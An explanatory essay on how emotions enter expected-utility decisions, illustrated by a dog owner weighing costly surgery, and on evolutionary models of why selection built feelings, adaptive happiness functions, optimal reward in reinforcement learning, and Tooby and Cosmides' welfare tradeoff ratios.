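# Emotions as Inputs to Decisions, and What Their Evolution Implies for Modelling Human Values

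## What it means to put an emotion into a decision

Decision theory studies how people choose, and how they ought to choose, when they are unsure of the consequences. For most of the twentieth century, decision theorists said little about emotion. Economists wrote about preferences and probabilities, and the psychologists who criticised them wrote mainly about errors of reasoning. *Emotion and Decision Making* (Lerner, Li and colleagues, 2014) describes how the field has changed since about 1970. Hardly anyone now doubts that feelings affect choices, but researchers disagree about how they do so and what it means that natural selection helped shape them. Both questions matter to anyone who infers people's values from their behaviour, including designers of artificial agents that must model human preferences.

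### The calculation

The standard account of rational choice is expected utility theory. Utility here means a number that represents how much an agent wants an outcome. To score an act, the agent lists its possible outcomes, multiplies the utility of each by the probability that the act will lead to it, and adds up the results:

EU(A) = P(o₁) × U(o₁) + P(o₂) × U(o₂) + …

A is the act, each o is an outcome, and each P is the probability of that outcome if the agent does A. The agent then picks the act with the highest total. Any procedure that scores options by the value and probability of their outcomes and picks the one with the best score is a decision calculus.

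Suppose an old dog will die without surgery, which has a 0.8 probability of success and costs 3,000 whether or not it works. The dog's survival is worth 5,000 to its owner, meaning she would pay up to that much for a guaranteed cure. If letting the dog die counts as zero, the expected value of surgery is 0.8 × 5,000 − 3,000 = 1,000, so she should pay. The same is true for any chance of success above 0.6.

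The example simplifies by treating a unit of money as a unit of utility. Daniel Bernoulli pointed out in 1738 that a rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of winning 20,000, while a pauper should not. Likewise, a bill of 3,000 reduces a poor owner's utility more than a rich owner's.

The theory allows the owner to be unselfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the case of a parent who would rather die than let a child die, and such a preference can go into the formula like any other. But the theory does require the sizes of the numbers to be meaningful, not just their order. An owner who put the dog's survival at 3,500 would also rather have the dog alive than dead, but 0.8 × 3,500 − 3,000 = −200, so she should decline. To work out what an owner should do, we therefore need to know how much she loves the dog, not just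 that she does.

The same formula has two uses, which people often confuse when they argue about emotion. Philosophers mostly use it as a standard for how people should choose. Economists have often used it to describe or predict how people do choose, and it does this poorly in many real situations. When a feeling leads someone to choose an option that doesn't have the highest score, that is evidence against the formula as a description. Whether the choice is also a mistake depends on whether one accepts the formula as a standard.

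### Emotions, moods and attachments

The vocabulary for emotions and related states is not settled. According to *Emotions, Moods, and Affective States* (Rust, 2026), researchers broadly agree that these states are pleasant or unpleasant but disagree about much else. The American Psychological Association has two definitions of mood, one of a short-lived state and one of a disposition that can last for weeks.

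In common usage, which is enough here, an emotion is a reaction to something. According to Lerner and colleagues, its parts include bodily changes, facial expression, a subjective feeling and an urge to act, such as to approach or withdraw. A mood is more diffuse and need not have any particular trigger. The handbook chapter *Emotions* (2017) contrasts anger with grumpiness, and the usual distinction is that anger has a target. An owner who is frightened of the operation has an emotion, while one who has been low all winter for no reason she can name has a mood.

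An attachment is a lasting emotional bond to a particular person, animal or thing that a substitute cannot replace. A healthy puppy of the same breed would not make up for the old dog's death. The owner does not feel her attachment constantly. She feels it as worry when the dog limps and as grief when it dies, so it can affect her decision through both the feelings she has now and those she only foresees.

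Rick and Loewenstein (2008) base their account in *The Role of Emotion in Economic Behavior* on that difference in timing. An expected emotion is one that a person predicts an outcome will bring. It is only a belief at the moment of choice, but it counts as part of the outcome's value. In their example, an investor named Laura imagines how disappointed she would be if she bought a stock and it fell. An immediate emotion is one she feels while deciding. It is integral if it comes from thinking about the choice itself, such as fear at the thought of the loss, and incidental if it comes from something else, such as the television programme that is on while she telephones her broker.

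Expected emotions can be added to the formula as one more term. Suppose the owner values the dog's survival at 3,500, so that surgery scores −200. If she also predicts that she would reproach herself for not having tried, and counts that as a loss of 300, then doing nothing scores −300 and she should pay for the surgery after all. But such predictions can be wrong. Rick and Loewenstein describe a study by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and others in which subway passengers predicted that they would feel more regret at missing a train by one minute than by five. Among passengers who had actually missed one, the margin made no difference to the regret they reported.

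Immediate emotions are harder to accommodate. We can treat the owner's dread in the waiting room as information, since she may learn from it how much she minds losing the dog, but this means giving up the usual assumption in economics that people know their own tastes. Incidental emotions are even harder to accommodate. If her irritation at the traffic on the way to the clinic changes her decision, then the decision depends partly on something unrelated to its consequences.

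Some evidence suggests that this happens on a large scale. David Hirshleifer and Tyler Shumway studied stock markets in 26 countries from 1982 to 1997 and found higher returns on days that were sunnier than usual for the season. Their explanation, that investors mistake a good mood for good prospects, is a conjecture based on this correlation.

### Four places where an emotion can act

In the dog's case, emotion could affect four parts of the decision: the value of an outcome, its probability, the weight given to one goal against another, and the decision procedure as a whole.

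Few people would buy an old dog that needs an operation, so it is the owner's attachment that makes the operation worth paying for. For *The Impact of Pet Health Insurance on Dog Owners’ Spending*, veterinary researchers studied a similar choice by asking owners to imagine a grave diagnosis and choose between euthanasia and treatments at $1,000, $3,000 and $10,000, with better health at each higher price. *Cat and dog owners’ expectations and attitudes towards advanced veterinary care*, which covers the UK, Austria and Denmark, cites earlier findings that a stronger bond makes owners more willing to accept costly or prolonged treatment, and that some owners put off their own medical care for the sake of a pet. Another European comparison, *Do people really care less about their cats than about their dogs?*, measures caring by both an attachment questionnaire and willingness to pay, on the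 reasoning that sincere feeling should show up in spending. Willingness to pay is a rough measure of attachment because it also depends on how much money the owner has.

Fear can change the probability a person uses in a decision. The surgeon's figure is 0.8, but a frightened owner may decide as if it were 0.5, which gives 0.5 × 5,000 − 3,000 = −500. She now declines the surgery, although what she wants has not changed. In experiments that Lerner and colleagues review, participants whom researchers had made fearful judged future events more pessimistically than those made angry. Fear and anger are both unpleasant, so feeling bad in general cannot explain the difference.

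A strong feeling may also change how much a probability estimate affects a decision without changing the estimate itself. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee found that what people would pay to avoid losing $20 depended heavily on how likely the loss was, but what they would pay to avoid an electric shock hardly varied with its likelihood. An owner who feels this strongly may believe the surgeon's estimate of 0.8 and still be able to think only about whether the dog could die during surgery.

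An emotion can also change how much weight a person gives each goal. The owner wants the dog to live, but she also wants to keep her savings. If anxiety about money makes her count every unit of cost one and a half times, the sum becomes 0.8 × 5,000 − 1.5 × 3,000 = −500. An experiment by Dan Ariely and George Loewenstein shows how a weight might shift while beliefs stay the same. Men who answered questions while sexually aroused were less likely than others to say that they would use a condom, but just as likely to agree that withdrawal can still lead to pregnancy. The questions were hypothetical, and Rick and Loewenstein call the results preliminary.

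Incidental feelings may also change the weights. Lerner and colleagues illustrate their model with a woman whose dog has just died and who must choose between $50 now and $100 in a month. Her sadness has nothing to do with the offer, but they expect it to make her more likely to take the $50, because in earlier experiments sadness made people more impatient for rewards.

Fear and money worries each brought the owner's score to −500. Someone who saw only that she left the clinic without booking the operation could not tell whether she was afraid, was worried about money, or valued the dog at less than 3,750, the value at which an operation with a 0.8 chance of success breaks even.

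Lastly, an emotion can change the procedure a person uses to decide. The owner may refuse to say what her dog is worth because, to her, it is not the kind of thing that has a price. She seems to be refusing the comparison altogether, rather than giving the dog an infinite value. An infinite value would imply that she should sell her house for a one-in-a-million chance of a cure, which most people who talk this way would not do. Philosophers call goods that can't be measured on a common scale incommensurable. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on rivals to expected utility, lists them among four major challenges to the theory.

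A feeling can also interrupt a calculation or trigger a reaction before the calculation starts. In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) cite research in which difficult trade-offs caused distress unrelated to how good or bad the outcomes were, and this distress led people to avoid deciding. They also mention the driver who slams on the brakes in a skid. They replaced the word "decision" with "behavior" in the diagram of their theory because such a reaction hardly counts as a decision.

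Pfister and Böhm (2008), in *The multiplicity of emotions*, object to asking what emotions do *to* decisions. They call this the "influence-on metaphor", in which researchers picture a process that could run without feeling and is then acted on from outside. In their view, emotions do several jobs inside the process. Some provide information about pleasure and pain, and others make quick choices possible, direct attention to what is relevant or hold people to their commitments. This is a fair warning against reading the four places as four kinds of interference. Without attachment the owner would have no decision to make, so her attachment is not interference. We can still use the formula to locate a feeling's effect without supposing that an unemotional calculation was running first.

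### What the attachment evolved for and what the owner wants

Biologists use "fitness" for the expected contribution of a trait or an organism to later generations, including through relatives. A trait's evolved function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it, whether or not the trait still has that effect. In terms of fitness, the surgery looks like a poor use of the 3,000. The dog is not the owner's kin and is too old to be of much practical use, and the money could have gone to a grandchild. Yet the owner's attachment is real. It can lead them to spend all their savings, and they will grieve if the operation fails.

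LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes a principle from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides that applies to such cases: "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." Selection works over many generations on the average results of a trait, so it can't adjust one person's feelings to her situation in a clinic. The wiki gives taste as an example. If taste tracked fitness directly, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would start to crave lettuce and find cheeseburgers disgusting. They don't, because human taste evolved where calories were scarce and still works the same way.

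The owner's bond may have a comparable history. Such bonds plausibly evolved to secure care for children, though the point does not depend on that guess. She wants this dog to live. The reason humans can form such motives lies in their ancestry, and it need not appear anywhere in her thinking, conscious or unconscious.

The owner already knows that the dog will do nothing for her descendants, and she pays anyway. This answers the objection that she is pursuing fitness with bad information about where it lies, because someone who wanted descendants and had been misinformed would keep the money once told the truth. Her attachment to the dog explains the payment, though fitness helps to explain why people like her exist. Economists and biologists have built formal models of why selection would have produced feelings like hers rather than a plain wish for offspring.

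### Three positions and two questions

Some hold that emotions are terms in a calculation that natural selection shaped because it raised reproductive success. On this view, the owner's love enters as 5,000 and is weighed like any other term. Critics, including the social theorist Jon Elster, reply that emotions also alter the calculation or replace it, as when fear turns 0.8 into 0.5 or the owner refuses to name a price. Others stress that people can exploit someone's attachments to gain at that person's expense, as a dishonest clinic might by selling the owner an operation it knew was hopeless.

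A person could accept parts of all three, and much of the disagreement is about two questions. The first is whether the origin of an emotion affects what we should value. If the owner's bond turns out to be parental feeling directed at a dog, she might have a reason to discount the 5,000, or she might have learned where the bond comes from but nothing about what the dog is worth to her. The second is whether anyone can separate value from error in an emotional choice. When she goes home without the operation, her refusal may combine a mistake about the odds, a settled view about money and a horror of putting a price on the dog, and it is not obvious which of these she would want someone acting on her behalf to respect.

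## Why natural selection would build feelings instead of a wish for offspring

Natural selection favours traits that leave more descendants, so it is odd that people care so much about other things. Someone who valued food, sex and friendship only as means to having descendants should have left more descendants than her neighbours. Yet people want food, sex and friends for their own sake, and they often forgo children for other things. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, cite the demographic transition, in which birth rates fell while incomes rose. Most economists never encounter the puzzle because, as the economist T. C. Burnham observes, they take preferences as given. A few have tried to solve it with formal models, and their answer depends on who has which information.

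### What ancestry can supply and what a person can see

A wish for offspring would be the best motive for someone who understood the world perfectly. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) prove this in *Information, evolution and utility*, then examine what happens when understanding is imperfect, as it always is. A random sexual encounter has about a 2% chance of leading to a birth, and the chance varies with age and health. A mutation can easily strengthen or weaken a desire, but producing a brain that knew such figures from birth would take a far longer series of lucky mutations. People can't work them out from experience either. The economist Arthur Robson argued in 2001 that someone who cared only about descendants would have too few results to learn from. She could learn much sooner which foods were good for her if she enjoyed eating the right nutrients for their own sake.

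Rayo and Robson describe this as a division of information. Over thousands of generations, people who ate well left more descendants, and their liking for food passed to their children. No ancestor could pass on where the fruit is this morning, which the person has to find out for herself. Suppose she must choose an amount x to eat. Her fitness y falls with the square of the distance between x and some ideal amount that she can't observe. Ancestral experience points to an amount s, and her own observations point to t. Someone who had both pieces of information would choose

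x* = λs + (1 − λ)t

where λ is the share of the total precision that belongs to the ancestral information. A person who knows only t will choose exactly this amount if her utility is

U = y − [λ/(1 − λ)] × (x − s)²

The second term represents a taste for eating about s, whatever she believes about the consequences. If s is 8 pieces of fruit, t is 4, and the ancestral information is three times as precise as hers, then λ is 0.75 and she eats 7, whereas she would eat 4 if she wanted only offspring.

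Rayo and Robson illustrate the formula with an anecdote about hikers on Baffin Island, who worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although rivers are the greater danger over a whole trip. Ancestral information about large animals with fangs is precise, and people seldom have a good reason to approach one. Whether to cross a river depends on local conditions, so a strong inherited feeling about rivers would be less useful.

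In that model people reason faultlessly from what they know. Samuelson and Swinkels drop this assumption. Their agent must decide whether to eat something, with a chance p of surviving to reproduce if she eats it and q if she doesn't. She forms an impression of each chance, but she can't adjust for the fact that one impression may be more reliable than the other. Survival has a utility of 1, and the act of eating has a utility of its own, y (no longer the fitness of the last model). She eats when

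y + (estimated p − estimated q) > 0

In one of their examples, p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and she judges it accurately. The true q is always 1/3, but her estimate of it is random over the same range. If she has no liking for food as such, she survives half the time. When the two chances look equal to her, p is 1/2 on average and q is really 1/3, so she refuses food she should eat. The best value of y, the strength of her liking for food, is 1/3, which raises her survival rate to about 52.5%. Someone who knew the true q would survive 55.6% of the time.

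In general, y should make her undecided exactly where the true chances are equal on average. The strength of a liking therefore measures how badly people would misjudge close cases without it, not how much the thing contributed to fitness. People need no separate pleasure in courtship if they enjoy sex and know what leads to it. The urge to blink becomes overpowering within seconds, and Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is because people hardly ever have reliable information that not blinking would be a good idea. To infer a feeling's evolved function from its intensity, we would therefore also need to know what our ancestors tended to get wrong.

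### Cues and options left unchosen

The same liking for meat has to guide both the decision to hunt and the decision to eat. A hunter deciding whether to set out probably has good information about the dangers. Someone whoolds back from eating a steak because food is plentiful is more likely to be wrong, since years of plenty are weak evidence that next year will not bring famine. A liking strong enough to make people eat the food they need would also send hunters out on days when they should stay at home.

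Samuelson and Swinkels show that selection can get around this by making people feel worse when they leave food they can see or smell. In one of their numerical examples, the best utility for accepting an option is 1/8 in a situation like the hunt and 3/8 in a situation like the meal. A utility of 1/8 for eating, plus a penalty of 1/4 for leaving visible food uneaten, gives both values. The penalty depends on a cue, a perceptible sign that triggers a feeling because it once accompanied a situation that mattered for fitness.

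This makes a person's utility depend on options she doesn't take. With a bowl of cashews before dinner, people would most like the bowl not to be there, but if it is, they would rather eat the nuts than sit looking at them. A dieter may avoid the steakhouse even if she is certain she would order the salad. Her behaviour looks irrational in standard theory, where an option she is sure to refuse can't make her worse off. In this model, it comes from a utility function that serves fitness well. If attachments work the same way, the dog's owner may find it harder to refuse the operation with the dog whimpering beside her than at home, even though she has learned nothing new about its chances.

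Information also helps explain why some fears resist argument. Samuelson and Swinkels compare a swamp, where each crossing carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of a fatal snakebite and is otherwise harmless, with a poisonous mushroom that kills 2 people in 1,000 and makes the rest ill. The mushroom is deadlier, but someone who wrongly thinks it safe will probably fall ill, realise the mistake and stop eating it. Someone who is wrong about the swamp gets no warning before a fatal bite. Selection would therefore favour a fear of snakes that persists even when a person believes the swamp is safe.

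### Happiness with a floor and a ceiling

These models explain what people have feelings about. Luis Rayo and Gary Becker asked how the feeling should vary with the outcome. Their 2004 paper, *Evolutionary Efficiency and Mean Reversion in Happiness*, treats natural selection as if it were an employer designing a bonus scheme. The employer can see what the worker brings home but not how hard she tries, and it rewards her with happiness.

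Suppose a gatherer puts in effort e and brings home y pieces of fruit:

y = π(e) + z

Here π(e) is her expected catch, which rises with effort but by less and less, and z is luck, which averages zero and is more often small than large. Her happiness V(y) must lie between 0 and 1, because a body can produce only so much pleasure or misery. She chooses her effort to maximise

E[V(y) | e] − e

that is, expected happiness less the cost of effort. The cost is not itself a feeling. It stands for whatever else she could have done with the time and energy. Selection favours the function V that leads to the largest expected catch.

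She keeps adding effort until a little more would cost as much as it adds to her expected happiness. To get the most effort from her, V must therefore make expected happiness as sensitive as possible to changes in her expected catch. If g is the probability density of luck, the effect of a small rise in the expected catch π is

dE[V]/dπ = ∫ V(y) × [−g′(y − π)] dy

Because small amounts of luck are more likely than large ones, g rises until luck reaches zero and then falls. The term in square brackets is therefore negative for catches below π and positive for catches above it. The integral is largest when V is 0 wherever the bracket is negative and 1 wherever it is positive, so the best happiness function jumps from its floor to its ceiling at the expected catch, π.

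Suppose the gatherer expects 10 fruits when she works as hard as she should, and her actual harvest varies with luck along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. If happiness jumps from 0 to 1 at 10 fruits, she has a 0.5 chance of being happy. If she slackens and expects only 9 fruits, the chance falls to about 0.31, a loss of 0.19. If happiness instead rose steadily from 0 at no fruit to 1 at 20 fruits, the same slackening would lower her expected happiness by only 0.05. So if the extra effort needed to raise her expected harvest from 9 to 10 reduces her happiness by 0.15, she makes that effort under the first function but not the second.

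The jump in happiness also has to be in the right place. If 4 fruits were enough to make her happy, she would be happy almost every day, and easing off from 10 to 9 would lower her average happiness by about 0.005. If she needed 16, she would almost never be happy, and easing off would lower it by about 0.001.

Rayo and Becker later changed their reason for the jump. Their 2004 draft relies on the cost of effort, although a technical aside already considers a person who makes small errors in comparing options. Their 2005 draft, *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, drops this cost. Instead, the gatherer can't tell two options apart if their expected happiness differs by less than some threshold, and she picks at random among those that seem equally good. If her threshold is 0.1, she can't distinguish an expected output of 9 from one of 10 when happiness rises steadily, but she can when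 it jumps. The best happiness function is again a single step, and as the threshold shrinks, the step moves to the expected output of the best choice.

Rayo and Becker's 2007 article keeps the title and approach of their 2005 draft, describing happiness as a measurement tool for ranking actions. The idea that people maximise happiness minus effort belongs to the 2004 draft. The published theory rests instead on limited perception, so it doesn't depend on people being reluctant to work. It requires only a limited range of feeling and an inability to notice small differences, much as an eye has to adjust to the available light.

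### Habituation and envy

If the step has to sit at the expected catch, it must move when that expectation changes. Suppose the gatherer finds a better grove and her usual catch rises from 10 fruits to 15. She is delighted on the first day because she expected about 10. In Rayo and Becker's simplest case, where one day's catch is the best guide to the next, the step then moves to 15 and she is again happy on about half her days. Because her happiness depends on whether she did better than expected, it can't show whether 15 fruits are worth more to her than 10.

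The amount of fruit other people gather matters because it helps show how good the conditions were. If everyone has the same weather, a gatherer's haul of 12 suggests poor work when her neighbours average 14, while a haul of 9 suggests good work when they average 7. A happiness function that filters out the weather will therefore make her unhappy when her neighbours do better than she does, even though their success doesn't reduce the amount of fruit she has.

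When Rayo and Becker combine the two effects, the step sits at the amount she gathered the day before plus the change in her neighbours' average. If she gathered 10 yesterday and that average rose from 12 yesterday to 15 today, she needs 13 today to reach the step. If the average stays at 15 tomorrow, the extra 3 is no longer added. So she gets used to her neighbours' good fortune as well as her own, and envy fades.

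Psychologists had documented habituation and social comparison long before Rayo and Becker built their model to account for them. The model's prediction that envy fades is more distinctive. Rayo and Becker support it indirectly, citing findings that people adapt almost fully to their own income, that they mind when others earn more, and that a general rise in income doesn't make a country less happy in the long run. In a linear model, these findings can all hold only if other people's past income makes a person happier, other things being equal. This inference relies on broad averages, and a direct test would have to follow individuals after their neighbours grew richer.

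### Why a forecast of happiness might be wrong by design

People who think about moving to California expect to be much happier there, but Californians are no happier than other Americans. In *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, Robson and Samuelson (2011) explain such errors with a moving step in the utility function. They distinguish decision utility, which guides a choice and depends on expected emotions, from experienced utility, which follows the choice.

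Suppose a gatherer chooses where to live and then works there for two seasons, and a good choice is expected to yield 10 units of fitness in each. While choosing, she expects a total above 20 to make her happy. She moves, has a lucky first season and gets 14. Her threshold for happiness then rises to 24, the 14 she already has plus the 10 she should get next, because that level best guides her work in the second season. If she then gets 8, her total of 22 feels like a failure, even though she would have considered it a success when she was choosing.

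In the simplest version of the model, foreseeing the shift would lower her fitness. She would realise that her chance of being happy in the second season will be one half whatever she does in the first, so she would have no reason to choose her home carefully. Her mistaken forecast gives her that reason. Robson and Samuelson add that people have no duty to maximise fitness.

The model shows how such an error could be useful, but not that this is why people make it. It fits life-changing decisions, after which people have time for their expectations to adjust and more choices to make. It fits less well with the subway passengers who overestimated how much a narrow miss would add to their regret, since they had little left to decide.

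### A learner that does better on a different reward

Economists' models start from an ideal solution and work out what it looks like. Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, have searched for such solutions by simulation. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the fitness function F, which scores an agent's whole life, from the reward function r, which the agent learns from while it is alive. The optimal reward function is the one that gives the highest fitness on average:

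r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

where h is the history of a life spent learning from r, and the average covers many environments. One candidate for r is fitness itself.

The researchers put a simple learning agent in a grid of 36 squares divided into four rooms. Two boxes stood in different corners of the grid, and their positions changed from one life to the next. A closed box always held food, but the agent had to open it and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. An open box had a 10% chance of closing at each step. Fitness was the number of times the agent ate. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on whether the agent was hungry and whether each box was open, half-open or closed. They averaged the results over 200 sampled environments.

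In one version, food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, a life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half. In both, the best reward function led to more eating than the best one based on fitness alone. In the version with the empty boxes, the best function gave an agent that had just eaten 0.5 if both boxes were open and 0.3 if only one was. A hungry agent got −0.01 when a box was half-open and −0.05 otherwise, so opening a box reduced the penalty even when the box was empty. The best fitness-based function gave 0.5 for having eaten and −0.01 for being hungry, whatever the state of the boxes.

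An agent with a fitness-based reward, given only for eating, can't learn that opening boxes is worthwhile during the half of its life before food appears. An agent that is also rewarded for opening boxes learns the way to each one before the food arrives. It then ran back and forth between the two boxes, while the other agent mostly waited beside one. Some other reward functions made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents ate less.

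Because the search included rewards based on fitness, the winning reward was certain to do at least as well as those. In the experiment it did better, by rewarding something like play. But the researchers designed the world for this demonstration. They chose which features a reward could depend on, and they set the rate at which boxes closed so that moving between them would be advantageous. They also searched the possible rewards more or less exhaustively, which natural selection does not do.

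### What the models take for granted

These economic models all describe the end point of evolution, when the best utility function has already spread through the population and the environment has held still. Rayo and Becker acknowledge that selection by small steps can stop at a solution that is better only than its near neighbours, though in their own model the only such solution is the best one. Samuelson and Swinkels reply that their result needs only easy changes, such as liking steak a little more. Both replies concern the route to the end point, and neither shows that ancestral conditions were steady enough for anyone to reach it. *Between Pleasure and Contentment* uses agent-based simulations to model the evolutionary process itself, and finds that giving more weight to long-term happiness matters more where food is scarce. Populations with different histories might therefore have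 evolved different feelings.

The shape of the happiness function also depends on the model's details. *Why known unknowns may be better than knowns*, a reply to Rayo and Becker, assumes that people can draw conclusions from their own inability to tell options apart. For example, someone who can see that A is better than C, but can't distinguish B from either, can infer that B lies between them. People who reason like this choose almost perfectly however coarse their feelings are, and selection then favours a different function. Rayo and Becker expect a smoother curve if extreme feelings strain the body. The models still support the weaker claim that feelings should respond most strongly to differences near what a person has reason to expect, provided that people can't easily reason their way around coarse feelings.

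Utility and fitness are different things in every model. Fitness determines which utility function spreads, while the person pursues whatever that function rewards. The two are easy to confuse because they lead to much the same behaviour under the conditions that shaped the function. Robson and Samuelson note that if people make only small errors, their choices will look to an observer like those of someone maximising fitness. The observer could tell the difference only when conditions changed. Contraception is one such change, since it allows people to have sex without having children, and many choose to. Costly surgery for pets is another, as the example of the dog's owner shows.

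The assumption of a single scale is harder to defend. Rayo and Becker reduce wealth, health, sex and the well-being of friends and kin to one number, and all emotions to another. An animal could instead follow fixed priorities, such as fleeing from predators first, then drinking, then eating, and it would often behave as if it were weighing one thing against another.

The best argument for a common scale is that fixed priorities work badly when needs vary by degree, as when a very thirsty animal faces a slight risk of meeting a predator at the waterhole. A separate rule for every pair of goods would also be cumbersome, since ten goods make 45 pairs but need only ten values on a common scale. This is a reason to expect a common scale for goods that our ancestors often had to trade against each other. The argument is much weaker for goods they seldom or never had to compare, such as savings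 and the life of a particular companion. The owner who can't say what her dog is worth may have no hidden figure for it. A single scale also doesn't explain why fear, anger and grief feel so different and lead to such different actions, since one signal that varied between good and bad would have been enough for everything in these models.

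## The case that emotions measure what is at stake

Tooby and Cosmides (2008) argue in *The Evolutionary Psychology of the Emotions* that fear, anger and grief feel different because each evolved to deal with a different kind of situation. They describe the mind as a set of specialised programs for tasks such as recognising faces, finding food, choosing mates and regulating sleep. Programs that work well alone can interfere with one another. For example, a person can't fall asleep while running from a lion. Tooby and Cosmides define an emotion as a program that coordinates the others by switching some on, switching some off and adjusting the rest.

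Natural selection could build such a program only for situations that recurred over many generations, that people could detect, and that had serious consequences for those who responded badly. Tooby and Cosmides call each run of the program a bet, because it prepares mind and body in the way that worked best on average for ancestors who met the same cues, and that response can be wrong on any one occasion. They argue that jealousy prepares people for violence because violence or the threat of it often drove sexual rivals away. Police and prisons have since made violence a bad bet, but jealous people still feel the urge.

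This definition is wider than everyday usage. Tooby and Cosmides count the malaise of an infection as an emotion, because it diverts energy from activity to the immune system, and they would even include coma. They also don't require a conscious feeling, since people can behave as if they have an emotion while denying that they feel it.

### Fear of being stalked

Their main example is the fear that comes over someone alone at night who notices signs of a predator, human or animal. She hears creaks and rustles she would normally ignore and reacts on less evidence than usual. Hunger and pain fade, along with any interest in practising a skill or charming a mate. She wonders where her child is and who could protect her. A familiar path now looks dangerous, and a closet looks like somewhere to hide. If there is a lion, she judges from its eyes whether it has seen her, which may determine whether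 she freezes or runs. Blood leaves her gut, and her heart speeds up or slows depending on whether she needs to flee or keep still.

In terms of the decision formula, this one emotion changes probabilities, values, the weight on each goal and the procedure for choosing. Tooby and Cosmides regard these changes as parts of a single response that, on average, kept people alive, though a critic could call each one interference.

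Her readiness to take alarm at very little is the part that looks most like a defect. Tooby and Cosmides defend it with the case of a tree that may have a leopard in it. Even if the tree is 98% likely to be free of leopards, they say, a well-designed rule would usually keep a person from walking under it. To see why, suppose the path under the tree is a shortcut worth 1 unit of fitness and a leopard attack costs 1,000. The expected value of taking the shortcut is then

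0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −19.02

With these payoffs, the shortcut is worth taking only if the chance of a leopard is below 1 in 1,001. Suppose the chance is 1 in 200. Over 200 trees, someone who always takes the shortcut gains 199 and loses 1,000 on average. Someone who always goes round does better, even though her caution is unnecessary at an average of 199 of those trees.

This sum doesn't require a false belief, since a person who knew the odds and minded dying enough would still go round the tree. But Tooby and Cosmides expect emotions to change beliefs as well. A jealous person, for instance, needs less and less evidence to conclude that a partner has been unfaithful. As with the dog's owner, an observer can't tell from the choice alone whether fear has changed the person's estimate of the odds.

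The difference matters if the person then reasons from her estimate. Suppose the true chance of a leopard is 1 in 2,000, low enough to make the shortcut worth taking, but fear raises her estimate to 1 in 100 because an attack would be so terrible. If she multiplies 1 in 100 by the full harm of an attack, she counts its severity twice and avoids a path she should have used. The dog's owner who decides as if a 0.8 chance of success were 0.5 may be making the same mistake, since her fear could reflect how much she stands to lose better than it reflects how likely she is to lose it.

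### Stored magnitudes

To place good bets, these programs need information that a person can't see directly, such as how closely she is related to someone or who would win a fight. Tooby, Cosmides and colleagues, in *Internal Regulatory Variables and the Design of Human Motivation*, propose that the mind stores this information as magnitudes, which they call internal regulatory variables. In their first example, hunter-gatherers deciding whether to collect mongongo nuts seem to consider calories per gram, the size of each item, search time and preparation time. Models with all four quantities predict foragers' choices better than models with calories alone, so Tooby and colleagues infer that the brain keeps some version of each.

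Some magnitudes reach consciousness as feelings. Someone reading under the covers feels that she is suffocating when carbon dioxide builds up too quickly relative to oxygen in her blood, and she moves about until the feeling stops. The feeling works like the needle on a gauge. Other magnitudes never become feelings. For example, the kidneys respond to low blood oxygen by releasing a hormone that leads to more red blood cells. Tooby and colleagues suspect that many social feelings work like the feeling of suffocation. The variables behind them would include a kinship index, which estimates how closely related another person is, and a formidability index, which estimates how much harm that person could do in a fight.

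They add that a valuation of this kind can't be true or false. The same man may attract many women and repel his sister, and neither response is an error. However, the inputs to a valuation can be inaccurate. For example, a kinship index is an estimate of a biological fact, and it will be wrong when unrelated children grow up as brother and sister. So an emotional response can be open to correction only in part.

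### The weight on another person's welfare

The variable that does most of the work in the theory is the welfare tradeoff ratio, or WTR, the weight a person puts on another's welfare relative to their own when the two conflict. Righi and Silva Júnior (2025), in *Comparing predictions of anger in conflict situations*, state the rule that goes with it. A person helps when

WTR × b > c

where b is the benefit to the other person and c is the cost to the helper. Researchers can estimate the ratio from choices about money. In the procedure that *Why Motive Matters* describes, participants choose between a sum for themselves and $10 for a friend. Someone who would give up $5 for the friend to get $10, but would not give up $10, has a ratio between 0.5 and 1. Someone who would give up $15 has a ratio above 1.5. Tooby and Cosmides think people have at least two ratios for each acquaintance, one for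 when others can see what they do and one for when nobody can. An experimenter who records the choices may therefore get a flattering answer.

On this theory, anger is a way of raising someone else's ratio. Suppose your neighbour gains 3 from playing loud music and you lose 10. If his ratio towards you is 0.2, your discomfort counts for 2 in his decision, so he keeps playing. By getting angry, you warn him that you may stop doing him favours or may harm him. If he raises his ratio to 0.4, your discomfort counts for 4 and he turns the music down. He has reason to raise it only if keeping your favours, or avoiding harm from you, is worth more to him than what he gives up by considering you more.

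Gratitude raises a person's own ratio towards someone who turns out to value her more than she thought. Guilt raises her ratio towards someone when she finds evidence that it was too low. Tooby and Cosmides imagine a woman who has been keeping her meat because she believes her sister is well fed, and who then finds her sister starving. If the meat is worth 6 to her and 10 to her sister, she keeps it at a ratio of 0.5 and gives it away at 0.8. She also learns that the meat is worth more to her sister than she had supposed, and that alone could change her behaviour. But the theory also predicts that people should feel guiltier about harm they caused by accident than about harm they foresaw. Someone who foresaw the harm and went ahead would have little to adjust, because her ratio would already have reflected it. Tooby and Cosmides cite studies from 1987 and 1995 that found this, although observers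 usually blame people less for accidents.

Shame protects a person from a fall in other people's ratios towards her. Sznycer, Cosmides and Tooby give the example of eating a coworker's lunch in *Adaptationism Carves Emotions at Their Functional Joints*. If the convenience is worth 5 to her, and the low opinion of colleagues who might find out would be a loss of 8, the shame she feels when she imagines eating the lunch should be strong enough to stop her. In this example, the expected emotion is one of the losses weighed in the decision.

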